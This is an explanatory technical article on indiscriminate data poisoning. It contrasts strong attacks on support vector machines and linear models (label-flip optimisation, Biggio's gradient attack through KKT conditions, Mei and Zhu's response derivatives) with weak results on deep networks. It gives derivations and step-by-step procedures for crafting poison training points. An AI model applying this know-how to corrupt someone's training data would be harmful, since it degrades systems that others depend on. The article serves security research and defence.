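# Why data poisoning that lowers accuracy works on support vector machines and linear models but only weakly on deep neural networks

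## What accuracy-degrading poisoning is and how its strength is measured

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the examples from which a machine-learning model learns. Without touching the finished model, the attacker plants bad examples where someone else will collect them and train on them along with good ones, which makes the resulting model worse. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (Suya, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a spam filter that learns from its users' mail. A spammer sends spam padded with harmless words, and after training on it, the filter has trouble telling legitimate mail from spam.

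In indiscriminate data poisoning, the attacker tries to make a model err more often on ordinary inputs, without much caring which ones. Since 2012, researchers have shown that a few crafted training examples can do this to some simple models. The same kind of attack has usually lowered the accuracy of deep neural networks by only a few percentage points, and the reason is not obvious.

### The models under attack

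In supervised learning, a training set consists of inputs paired with labels, such as images of handwritten digits paired with the digit each one shows. A model has adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. A loss function measures how badly the model does on an example, and training searches for weights that make the total loss on the training set small. Test error is the share of examples from the same source, but not in the training set, that the trained model gets wrong, and test accuracy is the share it gets right. Much of this literature uses MNIST, a public dataset of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits.

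A linear classifier multiplies each entry of the input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and picks one of two labels by the sign of the result, $\operatorname{sgn}(w^\top x + b)$. An MNIST image has 28 × 28 pixels, so $w$ has 784 entries. The classifier's boundary is flat, with one class on each side.

A support vector machine (SVM) chooses its decision boundary by minimizing the hinge loss, $\max\{0,\, 1 - y(w^\top x + b)\}$ with $y = \pm 1$, plus a penalty on large weights. The hinge loss is zero only when an example lies on the correct side of the boundary by at least a certain distance, called the margin. Deleting examples well beyond the margin would not move the boundary. Its position depends only on the support vectors, which are the examples on the margin, inside it or on the wrong side of the boundary. An SVM can also draw curved boundaries using a kernel, a function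 that replaces the dot product between inputs, but most of the poisoning results concern linear SVMs. Logistic regression uses the same linear score as a linear SVM but converts it into a probability. Its smooth loss never quite reaches zero, so every example has some effect on the boundary, however slight.

Support vector machines and linear models have convex training losses, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. If there is only one minimum, an attacker can work out where training will end up and how that point shifts when the data change.

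A deep neural network stacks many layers, each a linear step followed by a simple nonlinear one. A convolutional network (CNN), the usual kind for images, slides small filters across the picture rather than giving each pixel its own weight. A deep network's loss is not convex, so training, which starts from random weights and follows the slope of the loss downhill, can reach any of many end points. Several of these may fit the training data about equally well.

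### Three aims, and two ways of touching the data

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than a hundred papers, sorts poisoning attacks by the attacker's goal. Indiscriminate poisoning aims to maximise error on clean test inputs. A targeted attack makes the model misclassify particular inputs, such as one photograph of a stop sign, without affecting the others. A backdoor attack trains the model to associate a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image, with a label the attacker chooses. It affects only inputs that carry the trigger, so the attacker must control some test inputs as well as some training data.

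Security writers call indiscriminate poisoning an availability attack because it makes the system less usable for everyone. They class targeted and backdoor attacks as integrity violations. These different aims require different measurements. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), for example, measures label flipping by performance on clean test data and backdoors by attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs to which the model assigns the attacker's label. A backdoored model can have a perfect attack success rate without losing any accuracy on clean data.

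Deep networks are vulnerable to other kinds of poisoning even though indiscriminate attacks on them are weak. Cinà and colleagues describe targeted attacks that work on networks trained from scratch, even with large training sets. They describe the search for "scalable, effective, and practical indiscriminate poisoning attacks" on such networks as still open.

An attacker can add examples to a dataset or alter the ones already there. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) consider adding examples more realistic, because altering them requires breaking into the victim's database, whereas anyone can put a file on the web for a scraper to find. Work on "unlearnable examples" does alter existing data, often the whole training set, typically to let the data's owner stop others from training on it. These methods can ruin a deep network's accuracy,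 but altering the whole training set leaves the network no clean data to learn from, which is a very different test from adding a few bad examples.

When the attacker only adds, the poison fraction ε is the number of poison examples divided by the number of clean ones. The share of poison in the mixed set is slightly smaller:

$$\lambda = \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}, \qquad \varepsilon = \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}.$$

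At ε = 3%, λ is about 2.9%, so the difference is negligible. At ε = 100%, λ is only 50%, because half the mixed set is still clean. λ never reaches 100%, however many poisoned points are added.

The simplest poison is a label flip, an ordinary input with a wrong label. Stronger attacks also change the input itself, within a feature bound that keeps it valid, such as pixel values between 0 and 1. An attack that changes only the input and keeps the correct label is called "clean-label". The feature bound matters because a linear model weights its inputs in proportion to their size, so an attacker free to use enormous values could do great damage with one example. Suya and colleagues criticize some earlier evaluations for generating poison that broke this bound.

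### The attacker's problem

Finding the best poison is a bilevel problem, one optimisation nested inside another:

$$\max_{D_p}\; L(D_{\mathrm{val}},\, w^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^* \in \arg\min_{w}\; \mathcal{L}(D_{\mathrm{tr}} \cup D_p,\, w),$$

where $D_{\mathrm{tr}}$ is the clean training set, $D_p$ the poison (at most $\varepsilon |D_{\mathrm{tr}}|$ examples, all within the feature bound), $w^*$ the weights that training produces, and $D_{\mathrm{val}}$ a validation set, clean data that the attacker holds back to check the damage. $\mathcal{L}$ is the victim's training loss and $L$ the loss on the validation data. In words: choose the poison so that a model which does its best on clean data plus poison does as badly as possible on clean data alone. The attacker maximises loss rather than error because error moves in jumps, one misclassified example at a time, and offers no slope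 to follow.

The awkward part is that the poison does not appear in $L(D_{\mathrm{val}}, w^*)$ directly. It acts only through $w^*$. To know which way to nudge a poison image, the attacker needs the response derivative, the change in the trained weights when the image moves slightly:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial D_p} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial w^*}\,\frac{\partial w^*}{\partial D_p}.$$

The first factor is easy to compute for any of these models. For an SVM, the second has an exact formula, which Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) derived in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* and used to move a poison point by gradient ascent. For deep networks, Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, call this approach impractical because the closed-form gradients take a lot of computation and are unstable. Although the inner problem is convex for an SVM, the outer one is not, so the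 2012 method finds a good local maximum, but a more damaging poison point may exist.

How much the attacker knows also affects what they can do. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including its training data, architecture and hyperparameters (the settings chosen before training), and a black-box attacker as one who knows little or nothing beyond what queries reveal. Gray-box attackers fall in between. They may know the architecture but lack the training data, so they train a surrogate model on similar data, craft poison against it, and hope it also works on the target. Lu and colleagues distinguish the case of an attacker who has the training data, the model and the training procedure but not the test set. The attacker in the 2012 SVM paper knows roughly the same things, so a difference in knowledge does not explain why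 one attack did so much more damage than the other.

Researchers assume such well-informed attackers to study the worst case, and Biggio and Roli write that perfect-knowledge attacks give empirical upper bounds on the damage. This is true only if the attack is the best one available, because a weak attack reveals little about the worst case even with perfect knowledge. Their survey illustrates the problem with attacks on trained models at test time. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov reported that their most aggressive attempt to evade a malware detector built on a nonlinear SVM succeeded for 0.025% of malicious files, and they suspected that the nonlinearity protected the detector. Biggio and Roli reply that the attack was suited mainly to linear classifiers. Attacks that followed the gradient of the nonlinear model did evade detection.

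### Three yardsticks

The simplest measure is the accuracy drop, which is test accuracy after clean training minus test accuracy after training on the mixture, in percentage points. For a fair comparison, the victim should train from scratch both times with the same procedure. The drop can be negative, for example when an ill-suited attack happens to improve the model. It also doesn't show the initial accuracy. A fall from 99% to 98% is only one point but doubles the model's errors, and Suya and colleagues concede that the ratio to the initial error might matter more in security-critical uses. Biggio and Roli recommend measuring at several attack strengths and plotting the whole curve, since the result at a single value of ε can be misleading.

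A second comparison is between the attack and the same number of label flips, usually random ones. Flipping labels takes almost no computation, so any further loss of accuracy under an optimised attack shows how much the optimisation contributes.

Suya and colleagues count an attack as effective only if the error it adds is larger than the poisoning ratio, ε. This threshold is a convention, but a sensible one, because an attacker who adds three examples per hundred and causes two extra mistakes per hundred has done little damage for the amount of poison used. Lu and colleagues set the bar higher and would like a drop in accuracy "far larger than ε". The test stops making sense for very large ε, because a model cannot lose more accuracy than it started with.

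An attack can succeed by one of these measures and fail by another. In experiments by Lu and colleagues on an MNIST convolutional network with ε = 3%, flipping labels by a fixed rule lowered accuracy by 0.01 points, and their own optimised attack lowered it by 1.11. The optimised attack was about a hundred times as effective as label flipping, but it failed relative to the share of poison because accuracy fell by less than 3 points.

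### The puzzle

Biggio and colleagues trained a linear SVM on 100 MNIST images to tell two digits apart. In the runs they chose to display, one crafted training point, a poison fraction of 1%, raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%, an increase of at least ten percentage points. Ten years later, the attack of Lu and colleagues, a leading method built specifically for neural networks, used 3% poison and lowered a convolutional network's accuracy by 1.11 percentage points. Per unit of poison, the SVM lost at least 27 times as much accuracy as the network.

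That comparison is unfair to the older models because the two experiments differ in more than the model. The SVM was trained on 100 images from two classes, while the network was trained on tens of thousands of images from ten classes. The poison was mislabeled in the SVM experiment but correctly labeled in the network experiment. The 2012 figures also come from example runs, and the paper reports high variance, which it attributes to the small samples. When Lu and colleagues used their attack on logistic regression, with the full dataset and the same 3% of poison, accuracy fell by only 2.79 points. A convex model therefore did not collapse under those conditions either, and the remaining gap is much smaller.

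The gap has four possible explanations, and more than one may be right. The data and experimental settings may account for much of it, since small training sets and easily poisoned datasets favour the classical attacks whatever the model. The attacks on networks may be badly optimised, so that damaging poison exists but nobody has managed to compute it. The attacker may have too little poison, because below a certain fraction no set of poison examples can make training settle at the bad weights the attacker wants. Or networks may absorb the poison locally. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) write in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* that a network can memorise poisoned samples without getting much worse on benign ones.

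## How the attack on support vector machines works

The simplest way to poison an SVM is to change the training labels and leave the inputs alone. In *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011) made a preliminary study of how well SVMs withstand this attack. They used a heuristic to choose which labels to flip, and proposed a defence that corrects the kernel matrix, the table of kernel values between all pairs of training points. In *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012) treated the choice of labels as an optimisation problem. Members of both groups later studied label attacks together in *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2022).

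### Choosing which labels to flip

In the 2012 attack, the attacker can flip up to $B$ labels in an existing training set of $n$ examples. Each flip turns a good example into a bad one without adding any examples, so the share of flipped labels corresponds to λ rather than ε.

Picking the worst $B$ labels to flip is hard because their effects interact. Each flip moves the boundary, so one that does little alone may matter a lot when combined with others. There are about $7 \times 10^{30}$ ways to choose 20 labels out of 300. Xiao and colleagues tried an exhaustive search and gave up after a month on a 12-core machine.

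Their practical method, called ALFA, replaces the bilevel problem with an easier one. It looks for a set of labels that the clean SVM fits badly and a newly trained SVM fits well. A model that fits such labels should do badly on the true ones. Each training input appears twice in a list of $2n$ candidates, once with its true label and once with the opposite label, and a variable $q_i$ records whether candidate $i$ is in the poisoned set:

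$$\min_{q,\,f}\; \gamma \sum_{i=1}^{2n} q_i \big[ V(y_i, f(x_i)) - V(y_i, f_S(x_i)) \big] + \lVert f \rVert^2 .$$

Here $V$ is the hinge loss, $f_S$ is the SVM trained on the clean data, $f$ is the new SVM, and $\gamma$ is the weight on the loss relative to the penalty on complex functions. The training set contains exactly one copy of each input, and at most $B$ of these copies may have flipped labels. ALFA lets each $q_i$ take any value between 0 and 1, then alternates between two easy steps. It trains a weighted SVM with $q$ fixed, then solves a linear programme for $q$ with the SVM fixed. After five to ten rounds, it flips the labels with the largest $q_i$. This takes about three seconds on 300 examples.

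Xiao and colleagues compared ALFA with flipping labels at random, flipping the labels of the examples nearest the boundary, and flipping the labels of those furthest from it. On artificial two-dimensional data with 100 training points, 20 random flips hardly changed the error of an SVM with an RBF kernel (one that measures similarity by distance), but 20 flips chosen by ALFA raised it from 3.2% to 32.4% on one pattern and from 5.1% to 40.8% on another.

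They then measured what share of labels they had to flip to raise the error to 50%, the level of a coin toss, on ten public datasets with 200 training and 800 test examples each. With the RBF kernel, ALFA had to flip between 2.2% and 22.3% of the labels, and it beat the other strategies on all ten datasets. Some of the smallest shares are less impressive than they look, because the plotted RBF error on three of the datasets starts above 35%, already fairly close to 50%.

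Linear SVMs were harder to ruin this way. ALFA had to flip between 17.3% and 44.2% of the labels, compared with 37.0% to 47.0% for random flips. At 200 training examples, flipping the furthest points first needed fewer flips than ALFA on four datasets and tied on a fifth, which contradicts the paper's claim that ALFA has the advantage over other strategies with both kernels. So choosing labels adversarially clearly beats choosing them at random, but ALFA's optimisation adds little to a sensible rule when the model is linear. At large budgets, ALFA did have the advantage of keeping the error near 50%. Furthest-first flipping pushed some errors past 50%, so that inverting the SVM's answers would give a useful classifier again.

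Xiao and colleagues also ran ALFA on the corrected SVM from the 2011 paper. The correction helped against random label noise, but ALFA still raised the error greatly.

### What training leaves behind

A label attack can only use existing inputs. Biggio and colleagues studied where an attacker should place one new point $x_c$ with a fixed label $y_c$. Because the point's position varies continuously, the attacker can use a gradient to improve it, provided they can compute how the trained SVM changes as the point moves.

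There is, because of the form of a trained SVM. Training minimises $\tfrac12 \lVert w \rVert^2$ plus $C$ times the total hinge loss, where $C$ sets the price of violating the margin. An equivalent formulation, the dual problem, gives every training example a weight $\alpha_j$ between 0 and $C$, the dual variable, and the classifier's score is

$$f(x) = \sum_j \alpha_j y_j K(x_j, x) + b ,$$

with $K$ the kernel. For a linear SVM $K$ is the ordinary dot product, so that $w = \sum_j \alpha_j y_j x_j$. Write $Q_{ij} = y_i y_j K(x_i, x_j)$, and let $g_i$ be the amount by which example $i$ clears the margin:

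$$g_i = y_i f(x_i) - 1 = \sum_j Q_{ij}\alpha_j + y_i b - 1 .$$

At the optimum every training example belongs to one of three sets.

| Set | Dual variable | Margin condition | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin points, $\mathcal S$ | $0 < \alpha_i < C$ | $g_i = 0$ | exactly on the margin |
| Error points, $\mathcal E$ | $\alpha_i = C$ | $g_i < 0$ | inside the margin or misclassified |
| Reserve points, $\mathcal R$ | $\alpha_i = 0$ | $g_i > 0$ | safely on the correct side |

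The dual variables must also balance between the classes, so $\sum_j y_j \alpha_j = 0$. Together these are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. Because the training problem is convex, any $\alpha$ and $b$ that satisfy them solve it.

*Incremental and Decremental Support Vector Machine Learning* (Cauwenberghs and Poggio, 2000) introduced the idea of tracking the solution through these conditions, as a way to add a training example to an SVM without retraining from the beginning. The algorithm raises the new example's dual variable from zero and adjusts the margin points' variables so that the conditions keep holding for all the old examples. When an example crosses from one set to another, the algorithm updates the sets and continues. The result is exactly what ordinary training would give. Biggio and colleagues kept the conditions but varied the position of the new point instead.

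### From a small move to a gradient

The attacker wants to maximise the hinge loss on a validation set that the victim never sees. With $k$ running over the validation examples,

$$L(x_c) = \sum_k \max(0, -g_k) .$$

Only validation examples with $g_k < 0$ contribute. For each of them, the attacker needs to know how $g_k$ changes when one coordinate $u$ of the poison point changes.

Suppose that the move is so small that no example changes set. Reserve points keep $\alpha = 0$ and error points keep $\alpha = C$. A mislabelled point sitting well among examples of the opposite class is normally an error point, so take $\alpha_c = C$ too. Then the only things that can adjust are the dual variables $\alpha_s$ of the margin points and the constant $b$. They have to adjust so that each margin point stays exactly on the margin and the classes stay in balance. Differentiating those two requirements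 gives

$$Q_{ss}\frac{\partial \alpha_s}{\partial u} + y_s \frac{\partial b}{\partial u} + \alpha_c \frac{\partial Q_{sc}}{\partial u} = 0, \qquad y_s^\top \frac{\partial \alpha_s}{\partial u} = 0 ,$$

where the subscript $s$ collects the margin points into vectors and matrices. This is a linear system with as many equations as unknowns:

$$\begin{bmatrix} 0 & y_s^\top \\ y_s & Q_{ss} \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} \partial b / \partial u \\ \partial \alpha_s / \partial u \end{bmatrix} = -\,\alpha_c \begin{bmatrix} 0 \\ \partial Q_{sc} / \partial u \end{bmatrix} .$$

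The matrix on the left does not change from one coordinate to another, so one inversion serves for all 784 pixels of an MNIST image. Writing $v$ for the vector $Q_{ss}^{-1} y_s$ and $\zeta$ for the number $y_s^\top v$, the solution is

$$\frac{\partial \alpha_s}{\partial u} = -\frac{\alpha_c}{\zeta}\left(\zeta Q_{ss}^{-1} - v v^\top\right)\frac{\partial Q_{sc}}{\partial u}, \qquad \frac{\partial b}{\partial u} = -\frac{\alpha_c}{\zeta}\, v^\top \frac{\partial Q_{sc}}{\partial u} .$$

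This is the SVM's response derivative. Putting it into the expression for $g_k$ and summing over the validation examples that contribute gives the slope of the attacker's objective:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u} = -\,\alpha_c \sum_{k:\, g_k<0} \left( \frac{\partial Q_{kc}}{\partial u} + M_k \frac{\partial Q_{sc}}{\partial u} \right), \qquad M_k = -\frac1\zeta\left( Q_{ks}(\zeta Q_{ss}^{-1} - v v^\top) + y_k v^\top \right) .$$

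The $Q_{kc}$ term is the poison point's direct effect on the score of validation example $k$, and the $M_k$ term is its indirect effect through the readjustment of the margin points.

Anyone implementing this needs the minus sign at the front, which Biggio and colleagues left out of the printed formula, as did the longer account in Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014), *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*. Gradient ascent using the formula as printed would lower the validation loss and so improve the SVM. Errors went up in their experiments, so the mistake is presumably in the text and not in the code. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) gives the gradient with the minus sign. The short formula also lacks the further terms that the poison point's own margin condition contributes when that point lies on the margin.

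Demontis and colleagues also point out that the gradient is proportional to $\alpha_c$. A reserve point has $\alpha_c = 0$, so it has no influence and its gradient is zero. An error point has the largest value that training permits, $C$, so an SVM with weak regularisation (a large $C$) gives each poison point more influence.

### An example with four points

A linear SVM with $C = 1$ and four training points shows the whole mechanism and can be solved by hand. The points are a positive example at $(1, 0)$, a negative one at $(-1, 0)$, another positive one at the origin, and a poison point at $(0.5, q)$ with a negative label. For $q$ between 0 and about 1.22, the KKT conditions give $w = (1, -q)$ and $b = 0$. The points at $(\pm 1, 0)$ lie on the margin, while the origin and the poison point are error points.

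The boundary is then the line $x_1 = q\,x_2$. It is vertical at $q = 0$, and at $q = 1$ the poison point has tilted it by 45 degrees. A positive validation example at $(1, 2)$ gets the score $1 - 2q$, so its hinge loss is $2q$ and the SVM misclassifies it once $q$ exceeds 0.5. The loss therefore rises with slope $+2$, and the gradient formula gives the same value. Both margin points have a second coordinate of zero, so the indirect term is zero. The direct term is $-2$, and the minus sign in the formula changes it to $+2$.

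At $q = \sqrt{1.5} \approx 1.22$, the boundary has tilted enough that the poison point reaches the margin on the correct side for its label and stops being an error point. If the attacker keeps moving it upward, its dual variable shrinks as $1.5/q^2$ and the weights become $w = (1, -1.5/q)$. By $q = 3$ the tilt, measured as a slope, is only half what it was at $q = 1$, even though the point is three times as far out. The poison distorts the SVM less because a smaller tilt is enough to keep a more distant point on the margin.

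The gradient formula is exact only while the membership of the three sets stays the same, so the gradient at $q = 1$ can't be used to predict the peak at 1.22. Because the membership can change, the outer problem is not convex even though training is, and the attacker has to take small steps.

### Why the attack can work on pixels

In the gradient, $x_c$ appears only through derivatives of kernel values. For the common kernels these are short expressions:

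$$\text{linear: } \frac{\partial K(x_i, x_c)}{\partial x_c} = x_i, \qquad \text{polynomial: } d\,(x_i^\top x_c + R)^{d-1} x_i, \qquad \text{RBF: } 2\gamma K(x_i, x_c)\,(x_i - x_c),$$

where $R$ and $d$ are the constants of the polynomial kernel $(x_i^\top x_c + R)^d$ and $\gamma$ is now the width parameter of the RBF kernel $e^{-\gamma \lVert x_i - x_c \rVert^2}$.

A kernel that draws curved boundaries in effect maps each input into another space, often of very high or infinite dimension, and separates the classes there with a flat boundary. Earlier attacks on nonlinear models worked out the best poison point in that other space. An attacker has no practical way to turn such a point back into an image or an email, and many points in the space correspond to no input at all. Biggio and colleagues instead compute the gradient with respect to the input itself. For an image, the gradient has one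 entry per pixel and shows which pixels to brighten or darken.

The attacker starts with an ordinary label flip, copying an example of the class under attack and changing its label. The attacker then trains the SVM with this point included, computes the gradient of the validation loss, and moves the point a fixed distance $t$ along it. In the version by Biggio, Corona and colleagues, the attacker moves any point that leaves the permitted range of feature values back to the edge of that range. The attacker retrains and repeats until a step raises the validation loss by no more than a small threshold. Retraining after each step takes little computation with the incremental method of Cauwenberghs and Poggio. To plant several points, the attacker optimises them one after another.

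### Two clouds of points

Biggio and colleagues first tested the attack on two-dimensional data, which they could plot in full. The two classes followed Gaussian distributions centred at $(-1.5, 0)$ and $(1.5, 0)$, with variance 0.6 in each direction. Even the best possible boundary, the vertical line halfway between the centres, misclassifies about 2.6% of such points. The training set had 25 points per class, so one poison point was a poison fraction of 2%. The validation set had 500 points per class, and $C$ was set to 1.

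Because the poison point had only two coordinates, the researchers could test positions across the whole square from −5 to 5. They trained a separate SVM with the poison point at each position on a grid and recorded the validation loss and error. They then plotted the path of the gradient attack over the measured surface. The attack ended at a good local maximum with both a linear and an RBF kernel, and with the RBF kernel that point happened to give the highest classification error in the square. The hinge loss surface also looked much like the error rate surface, which supports using hinge loss as a stand-in for error rate.

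With the linear kernel, the attack point moved to a corner of the box the experimenters had set, from −4 to 4 in each direction, and only the box stopped it from going further. An error point contributes $C y_c x_c$ to the weight vector of a linear SVM, so its effect on the weights grows with its distance from the origin as long as it stays an error point, and the validation loss has no upper bound. An RBF kernel never exceeds 1, so one point's direct effect on any score is at most $C$. For linear models, a reported error rate therefore means little without the bound on feature values used in the attack.

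### One bad digit among a hundred

The MNIST experiment used the digit pairs 7 against 1, 9 against 8, and 4 against 0. For each pair, Biggio and colleagues drew 100 training and 500 validation images at random, scaled the pixel values to between 0 and 1, and trained a linear SVM with $C = 1$. They measured error on the MNIST test images of the same two digits.

During the optimisation, the lower stroke of a 7 labelled "1" gradually straightened, the lower part of a 9 labelled "8" grew rounder, and a 4 labelled "0" acquired a ring of noise around its outside. Each poison image blurred toward the class named by its false label, producing something between the two digits.

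In the displayed runs, one image raised the test error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The attack starts from an image with a flipped label, so the error at the first iteration is that of a plain label flip. The error then climbs well above that level, so optimising the pixels caused most of the increase. The validation error was higher than the test error, which Biggio and colleagues attribute to the smaller validation sample. The attack also chose its pixels to maximise the loss on those 500 validation images, which probably contributed to the difference.

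Only the later account, by Biggio, Corona and colleagues, reports that each displayed run of the one-point attack was the best of five attempts. In a separate experiment, they added points one after another without restarts and averaged the results over many random draws of the training and validation sets. The error rose steadily with the amount of poison, but it reached 15–20% only when poison made up at least 4–6% of the training data, and the variance between runs was high.

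The factor of at least 27 between the SVM and the convolutional network came from the displayed runs. If the averaged runs began from a similar clean error, they imply a much smaller gap. The SVM lost at least ten points for a poison fraction of up to 6.4%, or about 1.6 points per percent of poison, which is roughly four times the network's figure. It still lost more accuracy than the share of poison it received, so the attack counts as effective by that test. But the larger factor reflects a lucky starting image and a small training set in which one example in a hundred carries a lot of weight.

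### Where the method falls short

Biggio and colleagues write that gradient ascent reliably finds good local maxima, and they could check this on two-dimensional data. With 784 pixels, nobody can compute the whole surface. If the best of five starts does as much damage with one image as an unselected start does with several, the local maxima must vary a good deal in quality. Biggio and colleagues call their own procedure crude, and their numbers are a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve.

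The attack can fail if the first image lies too close to the boundary of the class named by its false label, because a few steps can turn the image into a reserve point. Its $\alpha_c$ is then zero, which makes the gradient zero, and the attack stops without having any effect. Starting with an image far enough on the wrong side of that boundary avoids this.

Ideally, each step of the attack would go as far as possible without moving any example from one of the three sets to another. Cauwenberghs and Poggio can compute that distance because everything in their problem changes in proportion to the new example's dual variable. When the position of a point changes instead, the kernel values change with it, and the largest safe step is hard to find. A line search, which tries several step lengths and keeps the best, would mean retraining the SVM for each large trial step. Biggio and colleagues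 thought this would take too much computation, so they took many tiny steps of a fixed size. Demontis and colleagues later used a line search with at most 20 trials per step, and their attacks typically converged after about a hundred steps.

Optimising points one at a time is also a shortcut. Two poison points can strengthen or weaken each other's effect, but a point placed early stays in the position that was best before the others were added. Biggio and colleagues left joint optimisation and the choice of starting images to later work.

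The attack also assumes that the attacker has the victim's training set, which Biggio and colleagues call generally unrealistic. They suggest that an attacker could draw a substitute set from the same source, but they did not test this, and neither did Biggio, Corona and colleagues two years later. Demontis and colleagues eventually studied the question by crafting poison on one model and using it against another.

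The attack also depends, from its first step, on the attacker being able to choose the label. In many systems somebody else assigns the labels. For example, a spammer can send any message to a filter's users but cannot make them mark it as legitimate. The poison would have to look harmless enough for a person to give it the wrong label, and the optimisation does not include that constraint. For digits, the attacker can turn the optimised numbers directly back into a picture. But a spam filter computes its features from the text by counting and normalising, so there may be no message whose features match the point the gradient reaches.

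Biggio, Corona and colleagues propose training the support vector machine with a bounded loss, such as the ramp loss, to weaken the attack. The usual hinge loss keeps growing the further an example lies on the wrong side of the boundary, so one badly misplaced point can cause a large shift of the boundary. The ramp loss levels off, which limits how much such a shift can reduce the loss on any one example. However, training is then no longer convex, and finding the best boundary takes more computation.

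## How attacks on other linear models work

The gradient attack on SVMs uses the KKT conditions to calculate how the trained model changes when a poison point moves. *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners* (Mei and Zhu, 2015) applies the same reasoning to a broad family of convex models, including logistic and linear regression.

### The response derivative of a convex model

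Let $\theta$ be the model's weights and $F(\theta, x_c)$ the total training loss, including any penalty on large weights, when the poison point is at $x_c$. Training ends at weights $\theta^*$ where the slope of the loss is zero:

$$\nabla_\theta F(\theta^*, x_c) = 0 .$$

This must remain true when $x_c$ moves. Differentiating it with respect to $x_c$ gives

$$H\,\frac{\partial \theta^*}{\partial x_c} + \frac{\partial^2 \ell(\theta^*; x_c, y_c)}{\partial \theta\, \partial x_c} = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{\partial \theta^*}{\partial x_c} = -H^{-1}\,\frac{\partial^2 \ell(\theta^*; x_c, y_c)}{\partial \theta\, \partial x_c} .$$

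Here $\ell$ is the loss on the poison point alone, and $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of $F$ with respect to the weights. The mixed second derivative measures how the gradient of $\ell$ with respect to the weights changes as the point moves. The inverse Hessian converts that change into a movement of the weights, which is small in directions where $F$ curves steeply.

The formula requires a unique minimum and an invertible Hessian, and convexity alone guarantees neither. A convex loss can have many equally good minima, in which case the data do not determine a single $\theta^*$ to differentiate. If the Hessian is not invertible, the equation leaves the movement of the weights undetermined in some direction. Adding a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ on the weights makes the minimum unique and the Hessian invertible, since it adds $\lambda$ to every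 eigenvalue of $H$. (Here and in similar formulas, $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty, not the share of poison.) If the gradient is also smooth, the implicit function theorem guarantees that $\theta^*$ is a smooth function of $x_c$, though only for small moves.

The hinge loss has a kink at the margin, and its second derivative is zero everywhere else. The formula therefore gives only the poison point's direct effect and misses how the margin points readjust, which Biggio and colleagues had included. Mei and Zhu's formula for the SVM also omits this readjustment, because it treats the dual variables as constants. Mei and Zhu also claimed that their SVM attack was a convex problem, but Steinhardt, Koh and Liang report in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017) that Mei and Zhu have since told them this is incorrect.

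Mei and Zhu's attacker alters existing examples to produce particular weights rather than the highest possible error. The attack minimises the distance between the learned weights and those target weights, plus a penalty for the amount of alteration. For example, they attacked a logistic regression spam filter trained on 4,601 emails to make it ignore the word "credit". Their method needed an alteration of 232 on their scale, while setting the "credit" feature to zero in every email needed 390.

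Their regression example shows how much the penalty on changes affects the attack. From 1900 to 2000, the number of days per year that Lake Mendota in Wisconsin stayed frozen fell by about 0.1 days each year, and the attacker wants to hide this trend by changing the counts. If the penalty is the sum of squared changes, the best attack tilts the whole record and changes no count by more than about five days. If the penalty is the sum of absolute changes, the best attack alters a single count. With a slope of −0.1, that would mean changing the count for the first or last year by about 170 days, because each day changed in those years affects the slope most.

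### One bad point in a least-squares fit

A model with one weight is enough to show why the feature bound matters so much. Take a hundred clean points, fifty at $(1, 1)$ and fifty at $(-1, -1)$, and fit the line $y = wx$ by least squares. The slope is 1. With one poison point at $(x_c, y_c)$ it becomes

$$w = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sum_i x_i^2} = \frac{100 + x_c\, y_c}{100 + x_c^2} .$$

A poison point at $(10, -10)$ makes the numerator zero, so a poison fraction of 1% flattens the line completely. (If the line also had an intercept, the slope would be 0.005.)

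For this model the Hessian is $100 + x_c^2$ and the mixed derivative is $2wx_c - y_c$, which gives

$$\frac{\partial w}{\partial x_c} = -\frac{2 w x_c - y_c}{100 + x_c^2} .$$

At $(10, -10)$ this is −0.05. Moving the point to $x_c = 11$ should therefore lower the slope to about −0.05, and the exact value is −0.045. The slope keeps falling until $x_c$ reaches about 24, then rises again because fitting a more distant point takes less tilt, as in the four-point SVM example.

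Suppose both coordinates must stay between −1 and 1. The worst possible point is then $(1, -1)$, which lowers the slope only to $99/101$, or about 0.98. With a poison fraction of ε at that point, the slope is $(1-\varepsilon)/(1+\varepsilon)$, so flattening the line takes as many poison points as clean ones. If the victim uses only the sign of $wx$, as a classifier would, any positive slope labels every clean point correctly, so the attacker can shift the weight a long way without causing an error.

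### LASSO and regression

Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015), in *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, derived the response derivative for three linear models trained with squared loss. LASSO penalises the absolute size of the weights, which sets many of them to exactly zero and so selects a subset of the features. Ridge regression penalises the squared weights, and the elastic net mixes the two penalties. For all three, the derivative solves a linear system:

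$$\begin{bmatrix} \Sigma + \lambda V & \mu \\ \mu^\top & 1 \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} \partial w / \partial x_c \\ \partial b / \partial x_c \end{bmatrix} = -\frac1n \begin{bmatrix} x_c w^\top + (f(x_c) - y_c) I \\ w^\top \end{bmatrix} .$$

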